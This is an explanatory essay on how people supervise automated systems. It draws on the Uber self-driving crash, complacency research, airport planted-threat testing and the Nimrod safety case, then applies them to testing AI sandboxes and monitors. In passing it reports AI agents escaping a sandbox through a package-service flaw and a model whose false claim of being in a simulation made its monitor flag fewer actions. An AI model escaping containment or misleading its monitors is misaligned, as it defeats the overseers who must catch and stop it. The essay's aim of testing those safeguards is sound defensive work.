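| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay in braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
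| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had therefore worked, but the software misinterpreted their data. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

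Uber had deliberately added the braking delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. The operator received no alert when the delay began. If the danger remained after a second, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the crash completely, not if it would merely make the impact less severe.

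The delay used up nearly all the remaining distance. The length of road a car needs to stop is

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration).

When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and, by the NTSB's figures, was about 22 metres from her. Police tests showed that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, so it needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked then, but at a much lower speed. When the delay ended, it was less than four metres away.

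### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the maximum speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation,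 repeated the crash on a track with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The driver now had no one else in the car to spot hazards and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

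| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed one second, and used only if it could prevent the crash | No delay, and used to reduce the force of a crash as well |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on operators' attention | Occasional review of video | Camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |

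Uber solved the radar and braking conflicts with Volvo after the crash, so they had been engineering problems rather than permanent obstacles.

Each decision had a reason, but each also left more for the same person to catch. Uber could delay braking because it expected the operator to intervene. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it had foreseen the hazard, but it had not designed the software to expect it. Arizona's rules also relied on the operator. An order issued in March 2018 required companies to promptly send the state a written safety statement if they tested cars with nobody inside, but not if a person was in the car.

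An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. But the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. A car at 45 mph travels more than 500 metres in that time.

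### Cameras that nobody watched

Uber banned operators from using their phones and pointed a camera at each of them, so it had the evidence it needed to discover violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. But it reviewed video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and kept records only when it found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was.

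Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed video of the Tempe operator. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award. Nobody had checked her attention, so the lack of reprimands was little evidence that she stayed alert.

The absence of earlier deaths on the route was weak evidence that the software was safe. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an ordinary driver would be very unlikely to kill someone over that distance. The record also depended on both the software and its operators. Operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the NTSB report does not give the number of times they had to take over. As with the Therac-20, a count of how often the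 other safeguard, here the operators, had to act would have been more informative than the absence of deaths.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's limited oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

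Streaming a television show while supervising a car can be both misconduct and a result of automation complacency. The operator started the show before she reached the public road, so boredom during that drive cannot explain why she started it. But seventy-three laps in a car that mostly drove itself could have taught her that she could get away with looking down, and Uber rarely did anything to correct that impression.

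### How a reliable system weakens its supervisor

The psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had measured this effect 25 years earlier in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The program missed some, and the participants had to notice those themselves.

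For some participants, the program caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures. The others apparently kept checking because the program's reliability changed.

Participants who had no other task detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. They could therefore recognise the failures, but they missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel management. This makes Uber's decision to combine two jobs look worse, although a short laboratory session cannot show how well someone would watch a quiet display for a whole shift.

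A better program can therefore make the combination of program and person less safe. If the program catches a share r of hazards and the person catches a share h of those it misses, then

hazards missed by both = (1 − r) × (1 − h).

Suppose the program catches 90% of hazards and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the rest. Together they miss 2%. If engineers improve the program to 95%, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 30% of the rest, the two together miss 3.5%. Engineers who tested only the program would report that they had halved the number of missed hazards.

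Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard found this pattern in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI. Recruiters given higher-quality AI advice spent less time and effort on their assessments and were less accurate than those given lower-quality advice.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why designers put people in this position. Designers automate what they know how to automate, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator. This usually means watching the system and taking over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that designers may give little thought to helping the operator do either.

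People are poorly suited to both tasks. Watching means paying attention to something that rarely changes, and she argued that even a motivated person could not do this for much longer than half an hour. Taking over requires skills that people lose if they seldom use them, and the system usually hands over control when conditions are especially difficult. Automation also removes easier work that keeps the operator familiar with the situation. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her observation that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder.

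A company therefore can't fill the supervisor's job with someone who lacks the skills to do the work by hand. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

A study of Polish colonoscopy clinics suggests that even specialists can lose such skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. Afterward, the rate in examinations done without AI fell to 22.4%. The study compared 1,443 examinations but did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the decline.

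Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found complacency in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not remove it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not alert them to it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

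Their explanation is based on attention. People with several things to do take attention away from the one that seems least likely to need it, and the longer a system keeps working, the more evidence they have that it doesn't need watching. Experts see this evidence too, and may have seen more of it. Telling people to stay alert doesn't reduce their other work or change what they see every day.

### When looking away makes sense

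Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this kind of explanation in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They argued that a person with several duties should look less often at a system that rarely fails. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

A simple calculation shows what they meant. If a check costs c in time and attention, finds a failure with probability p, and prevents a loss L by finding it, the check is worthwhile when

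p × L > c.

As the system gets more reliable, p falls and fewer checks are worth making. An accountant who checks one in 50 entries from a program that has worked for years may be using their time well.

Moray and Inagaki proposed separating complacency from sensible neglect by comparing how often people look with how often an ideal observer would, given the failure rate and the person's other duties. By this standard, only people who look less often than the ideal observer are complacent. Researchers can apply it by tracking eye movements or recording what people open on a screen. In a 2008 study using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey listed the readings that participants needed to verify an automated diagnosis and counted how many they checked. They could therefore identify complacency even when the diagnosis was right and no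 error occurred.

The objection does not excuse what happened in Tempe. L was a human life, and the car was an unfinished system that Uber expected to make mistakes. An attentive driver had about two to four seconds to respond, so an operator who looked away for longer could miss a hazard until it was too late. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

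The operator also gets all the benefit of watching a show, while most of the risk falls on people outside the car. Looking away can therefore seem worthwhile to the operator even when the total risk to everyone affected far outweighs the benefit. Regular video review by the company changes this balance, because operators are then likely to face consequences for inattention even when nothing goes wrong.

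### Doctors and programmers supervising AI

Similar problems appear when people review the output of language models. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21).

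All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, and they were free to ignore its advice. The training did not prevent the harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm. The sample was small, and most people would stop using an assistant that makes serious errors in half of its cases. An assistant with a lower error rate would do less damage overall, but each error might be harder to catch.

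Evidence from people who supervise AI agents is less clear. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how programmers used Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. That looks like growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

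Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving every action to intervening when something needs correcting. Moray and Inagaki's argument supports that possibility, because approving hundreds of harmless steps uses attention that a programmer could spend on the few that matter. However, the figures are observational. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more corrections, and those who keep using it may differ from those who stop. The number of interruptions also does not measure how many errors users missed.

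The medical trial and the Claude Code data therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The trial measured how people responded to advice that researchers knew was wrong, while Anthropic measured how often users stepped in but didn't know how often they should have. To find out whether experienced users supervise better, researchers would have to give new and experienced users the same tasks with the same known errors and compare how many each group caught.

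### Countermeasures with measured effects

Several changes improve monitoring in experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues improved it by varying the automation's reliability, but nobody would deliberately make a real car less reliable at avoiding pedestrians. Testers can more safely vary the supervisor's experience in a simulator, or plant harmless faults, as airport security does. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, participants who had encountered automation failures during training later checked more of the relevant readings. Some still accepted a wrong diagnosis, including people who had looked at the readings that contradicted it.

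Another method is to give people the task back for a while. In a 1996 experiment with the same kind of flight simulator, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy returned the monitoring task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Participants were better at detecting the program's failures after it took over again. The method also lets people practise the skill they will need in an emergency, which addresses part of Bainbridge's concern. It is harder to use if the system works too fast for a person, or if manual control is more dangerous.

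There is less evidence that attention monitoring works. The cameras that Uber installed after the crash sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The NTSB welcomed this but gave no figures for its effect on missed hazards. Cameras also cannot confirm that an operator who is facing the road is ready to act.

Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo showed on a test track in 2018 that drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, until the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag of rubbish in the lane, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.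 Many had expected the car to deal with it.

That result also limits how much a second operator can help. Two people are less likely to look away at the same time, but both may assume that the car will brake. After the crash, Uber at least gave the two operators different jobs so that the driver could concentrate on the road.

When Uber resumed testing, it also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph and kept to a one-mile loop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about seven metres to stop from 25 mph, compared with 21 metres from the speed in Tempe. The lower speed gives a distracted operator more time to look up and makes an impact less severe if they don't.

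## Airport screening and the use of planted faults

Uber's operator missed a hazard because she was not looking at the road. Airport screeners look at every bag, but they are still more likely to miss a weapon when weapons are rare. Many airports therefore plant false weapons in the X-ray images, which gives screeners more to find and lets managers measure the detection rate. Software engineers plant errors to test their checks, and AI developers can do the same to test monitors and sandboxes.

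### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did, although they could look for as long as they liked. In 2007, the researchers repeated the test with X-ray images of bags. Volunteers missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

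People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players act as baggage screeners. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

When targets are rare, people usually detect a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says this suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target and stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. Both habits make sense in daily life, where an unlikely explanation is usually wrong, but they are dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

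Some of the misses in these experiments may be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who press the "no target" key repeatedly can start pressing it too quickly. In one experiment, volunteers who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes. Slips are a less convincing explanation for misses in a clinic, where a radiologist studies at least four images of each patient before deciding.

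Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, planted 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 normal ones in a hospital's breast-screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were not too faint to see.

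Besides the number of cancers, the two settings differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argued that this should have made them less careful, but the opposite happened.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same effect in newly trained US airport security officers. The officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they were better at finding weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

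### How threat image projection works

The idea of planting targets is older than airport screening. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to the real ones that radar operators and factory inspectors looked for.

The airport version is called threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener often has only about six seconds to search it, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. If the screener reports the weapon, a message says that it was false. If they don't report it in time, a message says that they missed one. For hold baggage, which the screener never sees directly, the machine can show a stored image of a whole bag instead.

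The machine records every response, so managers can calculate each screener's hit rate, the share of planted weapons that the screener reported. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

A hit rate based on a few images is imprecise. A screener who catches 27 of 30 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. With 270 of 300, the range narrows to about 86% to 93%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) therefore recommended pooling results over time and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners need to find.

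Managers also need to receive the results. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, ensure that every airport submitted complete data (GAO, 2016). Its full report, *Aviation Security*, charts the share of airports that reported no data in each year from 2009 to 2014. The TSA has since carried out the recommendation.

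### Does planting weapons improve detection?

The evidence that planted weapons help screeners find real ones is mostly indirect, because real weapons are too rare for a good comparison. Laboratory results are encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, though this also raised the number of false alarms.

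Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested an approach closer to the one airports use. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Some students also saw 50 extra displays scattered through the task, each of which contained a T and was followed by feedback on their answer. Students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays when the task included the extra ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

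A second experiment showed that the benefit depended on which targets were planted. Students looked for both a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The more often a letter appeared there, the more its detection improved. Eye tracking showed that the students did not examine more shapes, but looked more readily at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the improvement. Feedback was not essential. The planted targets seem to have worked mainly by making that kind of target feel more common.

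If this also applies to X-ray images, a library full of gun images will make screeners better at finding guns but do little to help them find an unfamiliar kind of bomb. The choice of images then matters as much as how often the machine shows them.

Planting targets also takes staff time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concluded that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

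### When the planted weapon looks wrong

Planted faults measure how well people find real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 planted images from their own machines and considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse.

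Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the machine added the weapon to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when the weapon was in a bag. A full bag has more places where a weapon could plausibly be.

Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted weapons on average, but Riz à Porta and colleagues warned that this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. If screeners caught 98% of the third of planted images that looked unrealistic, they would have caught only about 83% of the rest. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a false image instead of weapons.

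The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more planted weapons also do better on a separate certification test. As with automatic scores for AI coding tests, the ranking can be correct even if the hit rates don't accurately measure how good each screener is.

Undercover tests with real objects avoid the problem of odd-looking images, and they test the whole checkpoint. Such tests at US airports in 2015 had a reported miss rate of 95%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the European one, since the airports differed and undercover testers choose where to hide things. But it shows how much a routine hit rate could differ from the hit rate against someone who is trying to get through. Undercover tests can also be flawed. GAO later noted that the TSA had found deficiencies in its own undercover testing in 2015.

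### Planted errors in software

Programmers use mutation testing to check whether a set of tests would catch a mistake. A tool makes many copies of a working program and puts one small error in each, for example by changing "at least 18" to "more than 18". It then runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails has caught the error, but if they all pass, the programmer has found a gap in the tests. In this example, only a test that uses exactly 18 would catch the change.

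Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could catch them. Programmers leave these out of the score:

mutation score = errors caught / (errors planted − changes with no effect).

If the tests catch 150 of 200 planted errors and ten of the changes have no effect, the score is 150/190, or 79%.

This method could have revealed the weak test for Django's database password, described earlier. The test used only a password that was already text, so it would still have passed if a tool had deleted the line that converts other passwords to text.

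Planted faults, like the false weapons used in airport screening, have to resemble real ones. In 2014, the computer scientist René Just and colleagues compared planted faults with 357 real faults from five programs. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also caught planted faults that the other tests had missed. For the other 27%, the test caught no additional planted faults. A high mutation score, the share of planted faults that the tests catch, is therefore good evidence of the tests' quality, but some real faults do not resemble any of the planted ones.

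Fault injection applies the idea to a running system. Engineers switch off a server, cut a connection or slow a service down to see whether the system and its staff cope. The video company Netflix built a tool called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. A careful team decides beforehand what should keep working, limits how many customers the test could affect and makes sure it can stop the test.

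Fault injection can reveal a backup that never starts or an alert that goes to somebody who has left the company, but it covers only the failures that engineers think to create. If Ariane 5's engineers had switched off one navigation unit on the ground, the other would probably have taken over, because turning off the first would not have affected it. To find the common-cause failure, they would have had to give both units the input that broke them.

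### What thirty detections prove

Suppose a tester plants 30 violations and a monitor catches them all. If the monitor's true miss rate is m, and each result is independent, the chance of this is

P(no misses) = (1 − m)^30.

With m at 9.5%, the chance is 5%. A monitor that misses almost one violation in ten would therefore pass this test about one time in 20. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n trials with no failure, the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about

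3 / n.

For 30 trials, this gives 10%. A tester needs 300 detections in a row to show that the miss rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%.

Planting enough faults is harder when people do the checking, because people get better at finding faults when faults are more common. Evans and colleagues planted only 50 cancers in nine months to keep them rare. At that pace, planting 300 would take four and a half years. The radiologists' laboratory session suggests that a quicker test with many faults can make reviewers look much better than they are at work. A program that judges each case separately by a fixed rule isn't affected by how common faults are, so testers can plant them as fast as they like.

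### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Testers can use planted faults to measure a reviewer's detection rate. If two reviewers search the same material separately, testers can also estimate how many real faults remain, without planting any. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The first reviewer found ten of the second reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If that is the first reviewer's detection rate for all faults, then 20 is two-thirds of the total, so the total is 30. In general,

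estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

Together they found 25 different faults, so about five remain. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap.

| Faults on both lists | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first one found it. In practice, both tend to notice the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the material also contained ten faults that neither reviewer could recognise, their lists would not change. The estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 40, with 15 faults unseen instead of five.

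OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro, one by AI agents and one by engineers, show how such a blind spot can arise. If OpenAI had published how many tasks both reviews found broken, readers could have estimated how many broken tasks both missed. But both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that one automatic filter had flagged, so the estimate could not have included any broken task that the filter had passed.

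Two reviewers who work differently give a better estimate, but if one specialises in faults that the other ignores, their findings overlap less and the estimate will be too high. The figure is best treated as a guide, and usually as a minimum.

### Testing the boundary before a run

The simplest use of these methods in AI testing is to check that a sandbox is closed before a model enters it. The tester doesn't need a capable model for this. A small program, called a probe, can try to contact an outside address that the tester owns. A thorough check would have several parts:

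1. The tester runs the probe with the same software, logins and settings that the model will have.
2. The probe tries to reach the outside address from the model's machine and through every practice target and shared service that the model can use.
3. The tester looks for traffic at the outside address as well as reading the probe's own report.
4. The tester runs the same probe on an open network, to confirm that it would connect if it could.
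5. The tester repeats the check before every run and whenever someone changes the environment.

The fourth part is easy to forget. A faulty probe that can't connect to anything will report that every sandbox is closed.

A check like this would probably have exposed the open connections in Irregular's networks if it had included the practice targets. It would not have found the way out that OpenAI's agents used in July, which depended on an unknown flaw in the package service. Developers therefore also attack their own test environments to look for flaws that a simple probe would miss.

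OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it was adding automated probers to regularly test whether its controls worked as intended. Anthropic already asks outside testers to run a similar check before every evaluation. Probes could also test AISI's new network controls.

### Planting violations for a monitor

To measure a monitor's detection rate, testers can add transcripts of known violations to the ones it already reads and count how many of those violations it flags. They should also add harmless transcripts, as Evans and colleagues did with normal mammograms, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every violation.

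Testers can also use the result to estimate how many real violations the monitor has missed. If it catches 60% of the planted violations and has flagged 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones in total. This works only if the planted violations are as hard to catch as the real ones.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows how much the choice of planted violations matters. Its monitor flagged far fewer of the model's actions when it could read the model's claim to be in a simulation. A tester who planted only violations without excuses would have overestimated how well the monitor worked. A good set of planted violations would include some that come with a plausible but false explanation, some that the model never mentions in its reasoning, and some spread over many harmless-looking steps.

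Artificial transcripts may also look artificial. In AISI's closed simulations, GPT-6 Astra stated in most runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A monitor built on a similar model might notice the same signs in a planted transcript, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it judges real ones. Testers can reduce this risk by making small changes to real transcripts, much as airports add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

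A planted violation must not set off a real emergency response. In the mammogram study, the researchers gave the planted cases fictitious names and blocked them from official reports. They told a radiologist about a planted case only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. AI testers could likewise keep a sealed list of planted transcripts and tell a reviewer that a transcript was planted when the reviewer decides to act on it.

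OpenAI is also adding "deception-based tripwires". These are typically fake passwords or files that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm. Unlike a planted violation, which tests the monitor, a tripwire is bait for the model under test. The two work well together because testers can set off a tripwire themselves to check that its alarm reaches someone.

Few figures are available on how well the developers' monitors work. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of its incidents gives a detection rate for planted violations, with the number planted and the number caught. With those two numbers, readers could apply the rule of three.

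### Rehearsing a shutdown

On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert that reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to. A rehearsal on a harmless run could have revealed this. The tester would plant an alert without warning the staff on duty, then record when someone saw it, when they understood it, when they told the right person and when the run stopped.

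Rehearsals would show whether staff can meet OpenAI's new time limits at night or on a holiday, and whether its planned tool for halting evaluations stops every copy of an agent.

The rule of three applies here as well. An organisation that rehearses weekly would need about seven months to complete 30 rehearsals, and even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 10%. A success also counts for less if staff knew the rehearsal was coming, because they may have responded faster than usual.

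## The Nimrod aircraft and the use of safety cases

Probes, planted violations and shutdown rehearsals each test one part of a safety arrangement, so somebody still has to decide whether the results together justify starting a dangerous test or flying an aircraft. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long set out the reasons for such decisions in a safety case. OpenAI had one for its September training run. A safety case can reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to test for, but if it is done badly it can reassure everybody about an unsafe machine, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod.

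### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to run a hacking test offline. A very short safety case might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot contact the internet during this test |
| Argument | Traffic could leave only through the model's machine, the practice targets or the package service, and all three are closed |
| Evidence | This morning a probe failed to get out through any of them, though it connected normally on an open network |
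| Reason that would defeat the claim | The package service has a flaw that lets a model send requests through it |

Engineers call the last entry a defeater. The evidence in the table does not rule it out, because a probe that makes ordinary requests would not find an unknown flaw. Omitting the defeater would make the case look stronger without making the test safer. The developer could instead disconnect the service, pay people to attack it, or claim only that the model has no *known* way out and rely on a monitor to detect an escape by any other route.

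Most real claims depend on many smaller ones, and small doubts add up. If d₁ to dₙ are the chances that each supporting claim is false, then

P(all the claims are true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

If an argument depends on ten claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the whole argument could be as little as 80% likely to hold. A reader who checks the claims one at a time may find each convincing and still be too confident in the conclusion.

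### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft that the air force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, but investigators had photographs and recovered crucial recording equipment.

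The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to lead a wider review. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* explains that his remit included how organisations compile safety cases in general. He published his findings, with 90 recommendations, on 28 October 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had either overflowed during refuelling or leaked from the aircraft's fuel system, and had then touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The duct ran through a compartment beside a fuel tank. Escaped fuel could collect in this compartment, which had no fire detector or extinguisher. The danger had built up in three stages. The original designers installed the duct in the 1960s, engineers connected a cooling system to it in 1979, and the air force added permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in 1989.

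Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations worked on a safety case intended to find hazards like this one in the Nimrod. It listed the fire hazard as H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left H73 "open", meaning that work on it was unfinished, and "unclassified", meaning that it had no risk rating. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft later rated it "tolerable".

H73 was one of many unresolved hazards. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. An average over the finished hazards is little evidence of how dangerous the others are. Suppose an aircraft has 100 hazards, and engineers show that 70 of them each cause an accident less than once in ten million flying hours. Together those 70 cause fewer than seven accidents per million hours. If one of the other 30 causes an accident once in 100,000 hours, it adds ten accidents per million hours, more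 than the 70 combined.

### Who approved it

| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified |
| Ministry of Defence project team | Manage the work, accept it and deal with the remaining risks | Gave the job to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully and signed off the safety case |
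| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advise the team independently | Endorsed the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports |

Three organisations approved the safety case, but each later approval relied on the one before it, and the first relied on unfinished work. In passages reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

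He also described a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document a conclusion they had already reached. As with the Therac-25, a long record could not establish that the system was safe, and part of this one predated the aircraft's refuelling equipment. The assumption also explains how a competent engineer could leave a hazard open without alarm, since to someone who believed the aircraft was safe, the open hazard would seem to be only unfinished paperwork.

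Reviewers who do not read what they approve do not reduce the risk. Suppose ten of every 100 proposed systems are unsafe. A reviewer who approves all the safe ones and rejects eight of the ten unsafe ones passes 92 systems, of which two, or 2.2%, are unsafe. A reviewer who approves everything gives each system the same signed page as the first reviewer would, but 10% of the systems passed are unsafe.

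### Remedies

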